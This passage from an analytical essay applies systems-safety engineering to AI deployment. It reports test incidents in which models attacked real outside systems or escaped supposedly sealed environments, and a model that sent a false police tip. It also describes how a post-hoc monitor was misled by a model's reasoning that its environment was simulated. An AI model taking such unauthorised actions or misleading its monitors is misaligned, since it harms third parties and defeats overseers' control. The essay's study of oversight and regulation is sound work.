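| Unsafe control action | Why it happened | Remedy | Does the remedy depend on the model? |
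|---|---|---|---|
| The company starts a test when the environment is connected to the internet | The company and its partner misunderstood each other, and nobody checked the connection | Check that the environment is sealed before each test | Only if the model can break the seal |
| The company does not stop a test when the model reaches an outside system | Staff mostly reviewed a sample of records after the tests | Monitor tests as they run and stop them automatically | Partly, if the monitor relies on the model's reasoning |
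| The model attacks a system when the owner has not agreed to take part | The instructions set no limits on targets, and the model discounted signs that the system was real | State the permitted targets, and train the model to stop when it reaches a limit | Yes |

The top two rows support Kroll and colleagues. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been sealed as intended. The runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so people had plenty of time to intervene but no feedback. Anthropic did not find the earliest incident, from January, until August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had been relying largely on a single layer of defence.

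The incidents also give Khlaaf qualified support. A hacking test against a fictional target is a narrow operating domain, but nobody had told the models where it ended. When Anthropic reran parts of the Opus 4.7 test with added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead much less often. Clearer signs that the environment was real had little effect on Mythos 5's actions until the evidence was unambiguous. Stating the boundary is therefore useful, but some models also need to be prevented from crossing it.

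Anthropic now asks its partners to write boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of as descriptions of the environment. This makes sense in STAMP terms because a description becomes part of the model's picture of its surroundings and is false if someone misconfigures the environment, while an instruction still applies. Anthropic also asks partners to confirm that each task has a solution, because a model that cannot reach its intended target tends to look for another one.

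#### A monitor that accepted the model's reasons

The best evidence for the other side is in the second row of the table. Anthropic tested whether one of its existing monitors, which reviews records after the event, would have caught the incidents. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, leaving only the instructions, the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half.

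Removing the reasoning is not a general solution. In the research model's case, the monitor caught the incident only because the model had written that it was causing harm. When the monitor was given only the actions, it flagged nothing. A company could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and respond if either version raises an alarm, but it would have more false alarms to deal with. Anthropic has since built monitors that block an attempt to leave a test environment before it happens, and reports that these catch the incidents reliably.

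Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence and no goal beyond the assigned task, so this was not deliberate evasion. But the model and the monitor were supposed to be separate safeguards, and one mistaken line of reasoning weakened both, much as a loose sensor can mislead both the sepsis model and the clinician. A model that tried to deceive the monitor could presumably mislead it at least as effectively.

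When Anthropic replayed Mythos 5's actions with a program that blocks dangerous steps, the model often tried similar steps again. The program usually blocked those too, and the variations were simple, so this kind of guard may be enough for now, though a more capable model could make better attempts.

Other incidents from the same summer make it harder to blame the open connection alone. In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model still took unauthorised actions. OpenAI's models escaped an environment that was supposed to be sealed. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) treats such cases as a degree of lost control and places three of them at Level 2 on its scale.

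#### The choice of which model to release

The choice of model affects risk even when the rest of the system stays the same. Anthropic built a simulated version of the hacking test in which the only solution lay outside the permitted targets. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the testing was designed to provoke such behaviour, and the models acted harmfully only when they described some part of the situation as fake. Still, an analysis that treated the three models as interchangeable would miss a large difference in risk.

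Part of the difference may come from a decision by Anthropic's staff. The company trained two versions of Mythos 5, but only one practised on tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason and that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. The version trained without those tasks did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the gap was within the variation Anthropic had seen between training runs, and employees found that version much more usable. Anthropic released it and now calls removing the tasks a mistake.

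An STPA that included the training team would treat this choice as a control action, with the alignment tests as its feedback. The gain in usability was obvious to the staff, but the tests were too imprecise for them to see what they were giving up. This fits the pattern Rasmussen described, in which people can see the benefit of a small step towards the boundary but not how close the boundary is.

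## Who must enforce the safety constraints?

Nobody outside Anthropic had a say in which version of Mythos 5 the company released. Safety engineers would extend the control structure upwards to cover such choices, so that others control the company too. Dobbe's four conditions for a controller also apply at this level. The table covers two of them: the power to act on the company and a way to observe it.

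### The controllers above a company

| Controller | What it must be able to command | Feedback it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Duties for companies; powers and money for the regulator | Accident trends; evidence of whether the regulator uses its powers |
| Regulator | Approval, changes to a design, a halt | Test evidence before release; incidents afterwards |
| Accident investigator | Access to records, equipment and witnesses | Prompt notice of every serious accident |
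| Auditor | Access to documents and staff; publication of its opinion | What the company does, as well as what its procedures say |
| Insurer | The price and conditions of cover | Claims and near misses |
| Court | Compensation, penalties, orders to change conduct | Evidence that the parties must hand over |
| Board of directors | A delay to a launch; the dismissal of executives | Bad news that has not passed through the managers responsible for it |

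Most of these controllers are strong in one column and weak in the other. A court can order a company to change almost anything, but it usually acts after the harm. A board can stop a launch quickly, but it mostly hears what executives choose to tell it. Insurers need a history of claims to set prices, so they have more influence over car crashes than over rare disasters.

### How civil aviation divides the work

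In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies an airliner's design, the factory that builds it and each aircraft the factory produces. Airlines cannot carry passengers on a new type until the FAA approves it, so the manufacturer has to produce the evidence needed for approval. The FAA can also ground a type that is already in service.

The NTSB, which investigated the Uber crash in Tempe, is deliberately separate from the FAA, because investigators who had approved a design would have a reason to overlook a mistake in the approval. The NTSB cannot write rules or ground aircraft. It sends recommendations to the FAA, which must reply within 90 days but may decline them.

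Airlines must notify the NTSB immediately of accidents and certain serious incidents. Pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers can report smaller mistakes through a confidential scheme that NASA has run since 1976. NASA's analysts read each report and may call the sender for details, then remove anything that identifies the sender before adding the report to a database. NASA cannot punish anyone, and the FAA generally does not penalise people for an unintentional violation that they reported within 10 days, so a pilot who nearly landed on the wrong runway has a reason to report it.

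Leveson says that healthcare has similar feedback, but it tends to be less complete and less rigorous. She also says that some government agencies and insurers tried to promote safety by rewarding the groups with the fewest accidents and incidents, which gave the groups a reason not to report incidents. The groups reported fewer incidents, but serious accidents increased. A regulator that praised the AI company with the fewest reported incidents could expect a similar result.

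### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, a false sensor reading triggered MCAS, a program that lowered the nose to offset the effect of the aircraft's larger engines. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to climb.

Boeing analysed this hazard before the FAA certified the aircraft and rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", two levels below "catastrophic" on the aviation scale. Indonesian investigators explained that the process required an FMEA and a fault tree only for the two higher levels, so Boeing did not have to carry out either. The rating also allowed MCAS to rely on only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If Boeing had rated the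 hazard as catastrophic, the rules would have required a design in which no single fault could cause it.

The rating depended on Boeing's assumption, which FAA guidance allowed, that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds. The NTSB found that Boeing's simulator tests reproduced the nose-down movement but not the other alarms that a failed sensor sets off, so the test pilots had an easier problem than the crews did. A congressional investigation later found that in 2012 one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic.

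Boeing then made MCAS about four times as powerful and extended it to lower speeds. The FAA had delegated much of the certification, including the safety assessment that covered MCAS, to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's work on it was adequate.

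Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, though a jury later acquitted one of them. But the process allowed the low rating, the single sensor and the four-second assumption, none of which depended on that deception.

The FAA also had a warning but did not act on it firmly enough. After the first crash, it estimated that the fleet could have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing revised the software, and grounded them only after the second crash, when China and the European Union had already done so. Boeing's board was no better placed to intervene. When a Delaware court allowed a shareholders' lawsuit to proceed in 2021, it cited the lack of any board committee with direct responsibility for aircraft safety.

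The safety researchers Andrew Rae and David Provan distinguish "safety work", which is what an organisation does in the name of safety, such as assessments, audits and meetings, from "the safety of work", which is how unlikely the job itself is to hurt anyone. Some safety work mainly demonstrates to outsiders that the organisation is meeting its obligations, and Rae and Provan argue that people often assume, without checking, that it also prevents harm. Boeing's hazard assessment served to demonstrate safety, whereas the redesigned MCAS makes the aircraft safer by comparing both sensors. An outsider can apply the same distinction to an AI company's risk report by asking what the company changed because of it.

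### Who can stop an AI deployment

No country requires the developer of a general-purpose model to obtain a certificate like an airliner's before releasing it. The table shows what the main European and US arrangements provided in early December 2026.

| Arrangement | Who can stop a deployment | What outsiders get to see |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | The European Commission, within the EU | Documents on demand; the model itself, for an evaluation |
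| EU AI Act: high-risk systems | National authorities, once the rules apply | Technical documentation; reports of serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | Nobody, under this law | Published safety frameworks; confidential risk summaries and incident reports |
| White House accord | The company | Whatever the company agrees with its auditor |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Most internal systems, with some exclusions |
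| Four assessors at OpenAI | OpenAI | Whatever each agreement specifies |

The Commission has had its powers only since 2 August 2026. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Providers of the most advanced models must address risks of large-scale harm, including loss of control and cyberattacks (Help Net Security, 2026, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*). They can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are among the companies that signed all of it, while Meta has not signed (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The code's deadlines for first reporting a serious incident range from two days for disruption of critical infrastructure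 to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health.

The Commission's AI Office, which does this work, sent its first formal requests for information in August. (Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August.) One set of requests covered security, independent evaluation and monitoring after release. If the answers are insufficient, the office can evaluate the model itself.

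But it needs to know when to ask. In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU learned of the break-in from a company blog post, as the Chinese business journalist 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

High-risk systems are those that could seriously harm health, safety or fundamental rights. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists safety components in transport and AI used in robot-assisted surgery as examples. The act requires developers of high-risk systems to manage risk throughout the systems' lives. Much like the US Department of Defense, it ranks design first among the remedies, then protective measures, then information and training. In June 2026 the EU postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built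 into products, according to *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations* (Pala, 2026). The sepsis alarm would probably belong to the second group if it counted as a medical device. National authorities may need the time, because by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission who their contact point was.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. They must also send the state's emergency office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.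 By comparison, the EU's maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €20 billion would be €600 million.

Other Californian laws let the state go further by suing. On 16 November the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He alleges unfair competition and public nuisance, and wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices. OpenAI replies that it has strengthened its safeguards and that every major AI company faces the same problem. No court has ruled on the case, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, but the lawsuit has already produced feedback that no regulator had published. Bonta says in the complaint that the company disclosed to his staff more than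 80 cases in which it lost control of agents during tests.

The US federal government prefers commitments from companies to orders. On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports that the accord describes four layers of controls and audits, including internal evaluations, an outside audit and a board review. Each company is to form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by the same date.

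Those dates make the accord easier to check than a general promise. An internal team could also fill the gap that Carlucci and colleagues found, where no named officer could restrict a model, if someone on the team has that power. But Eastland's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* reports that the accord has no legal weight and says only that companies "should" adopt the controls. President Trump called it "morally binding". He also created a federal AI task force, but El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* notes that in early October it had no stated role in enforcing the accord.

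### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic has given six employees of METR, the independent evaluator, office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public without revealing the withheld information. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers need Anthropic's approval to publish anything.

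METR has shown that it will contradict a company. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. An auditor should be able to say this, but Anthropic had no obligation to change its plans in response.

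OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in November. Depending on the assessment, these organisations can see source code, training data, monitoring systems and models at different stages of training, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. Its team of six will spend four months at OpenAI and publish two reports.

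The terms limit what those reports can contain. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it cannot ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, as thezvi notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal, which would tell readers that information is missing but not what it is.

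In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to more people and it expects to deepen the arrangements.

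This rule matters more than the missing messages because it removes the feature that makes confidential reporting work in aviation. A junior engineer who has noticed a weak safeguard is unlikely to tell an assessor who must then inform the engineer's employer. The EU offers a better channel. Staff and contractors can report to the AI Office and answer follow-up questions anonymously, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). But this channel is for reporting violations, while NASA's scheme also collects honest mistakes from the people who made them. Nothing comparable exists for the staff of AI companies.

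Time is another limit. After the Hugging Face break-in, three outside researchers spent a total of six days on site at OpenAI and had to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents, whose output was often wrong or missing key details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.) Longer visits with a narrower aim have been more productive. METR reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. In Rae and Provan's terms, this work can produce safety as well as demonstrate it, because the company can repair each weakness.

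### Two months to report a false tip

In July 2026, during Anthropic's testing and internal use of its models, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police site marked the tip as spam, so no investigation followed. Anthropic took about two months to detect the tip and report it, a delay that the police called "unacceptable". The company disclosed the case publicly in October, along with other unintended actions on real websites, and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

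The harm was slight, but the delay would have been just as long if the tip had named a real person and a detective had believed it. The police could not have corrected the mistake, because they had no evidence that the tip came from an AI model under test. Only Anthropic had records showing this, and it was not checking them quickly enough.

Legal deadlines would not have helped much. SB 53's 15 days start when a company discovers an incident, so a company that looks less carefully can report later. The law also counts loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, so a false tip that hurt nobody would probably not qualify. The aviation schemes collect minor events because they can reveal a weakness before it kills someone. To get the same benefit from AI companies, a regulator would have to limit how long they can take to detect an unauthorised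 action, then test them by planting such actions and timing the response.

### Can outsiders keep up with the developers?

One argument against outside enforcement is that AI develops quickly. A detailed rule written for a model that answers questions may be useless for an agent that runs programs for a day. Europe postponed its rules for stand-alone high-risk systems by 16 months because companies and regulators were not ready for them. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the EU's AI Act demands too much of these systems and that the delay postponed those demands without fixing them. A mistaken order can also do harm. If a regulator withdrew a model that a hospital's sepsis alarm relied on, the ward would suddenly lose its warnings.

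Developers also know far more about their models than anyone else. The Trump administration relies on this knowledge when it makes companies responsible for policing themselves. Jay Clayton, who leads its task force, has cited finance, where regulators developed risk models with the industry.

Boeing knew about the test pilot who took more than 10 seconds and the FAA did not, but this knowledge did not make Boeing's aircraft safe. The certification process lacked a person who had the information, could stop certification and had no stake in the delivery date. Developers should therefore have to disclose what they know, and their engineers should be allowed to explain it, but developers should not decide alone whether a risk is acceptable. The NTSB already works this way. Manufacturers help its investigators establish the facts of an accident, but they take no part in the analysis or in deciding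 the probable cause.

The objection about speed is stronger, but it applies mainly to rules that prescribe a particular technique. A regulator can instead require the developer to argue that the system is safe, as the offshore regulators did with safety cases, and keep the power to reject that argument. The regulator would still need staff who can tell a good argument from a bad one. The FAA's experience with MCAS shows that a formal power is of little use without them.

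Recent incidents also suggest that a lack of technical knowledge is not the main obstacle. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) say that developers could have prevented many recent AI incidents with existing methods. Their statement of research priorities, which has contributors from AI companies, governments and universities, calls for stronger incentives and accountability as well as better research. In the hacking tests that reached real organisations, for example, checking that the environment was sealed required no new science. An outside enforcer could have required that check without understanding the model.
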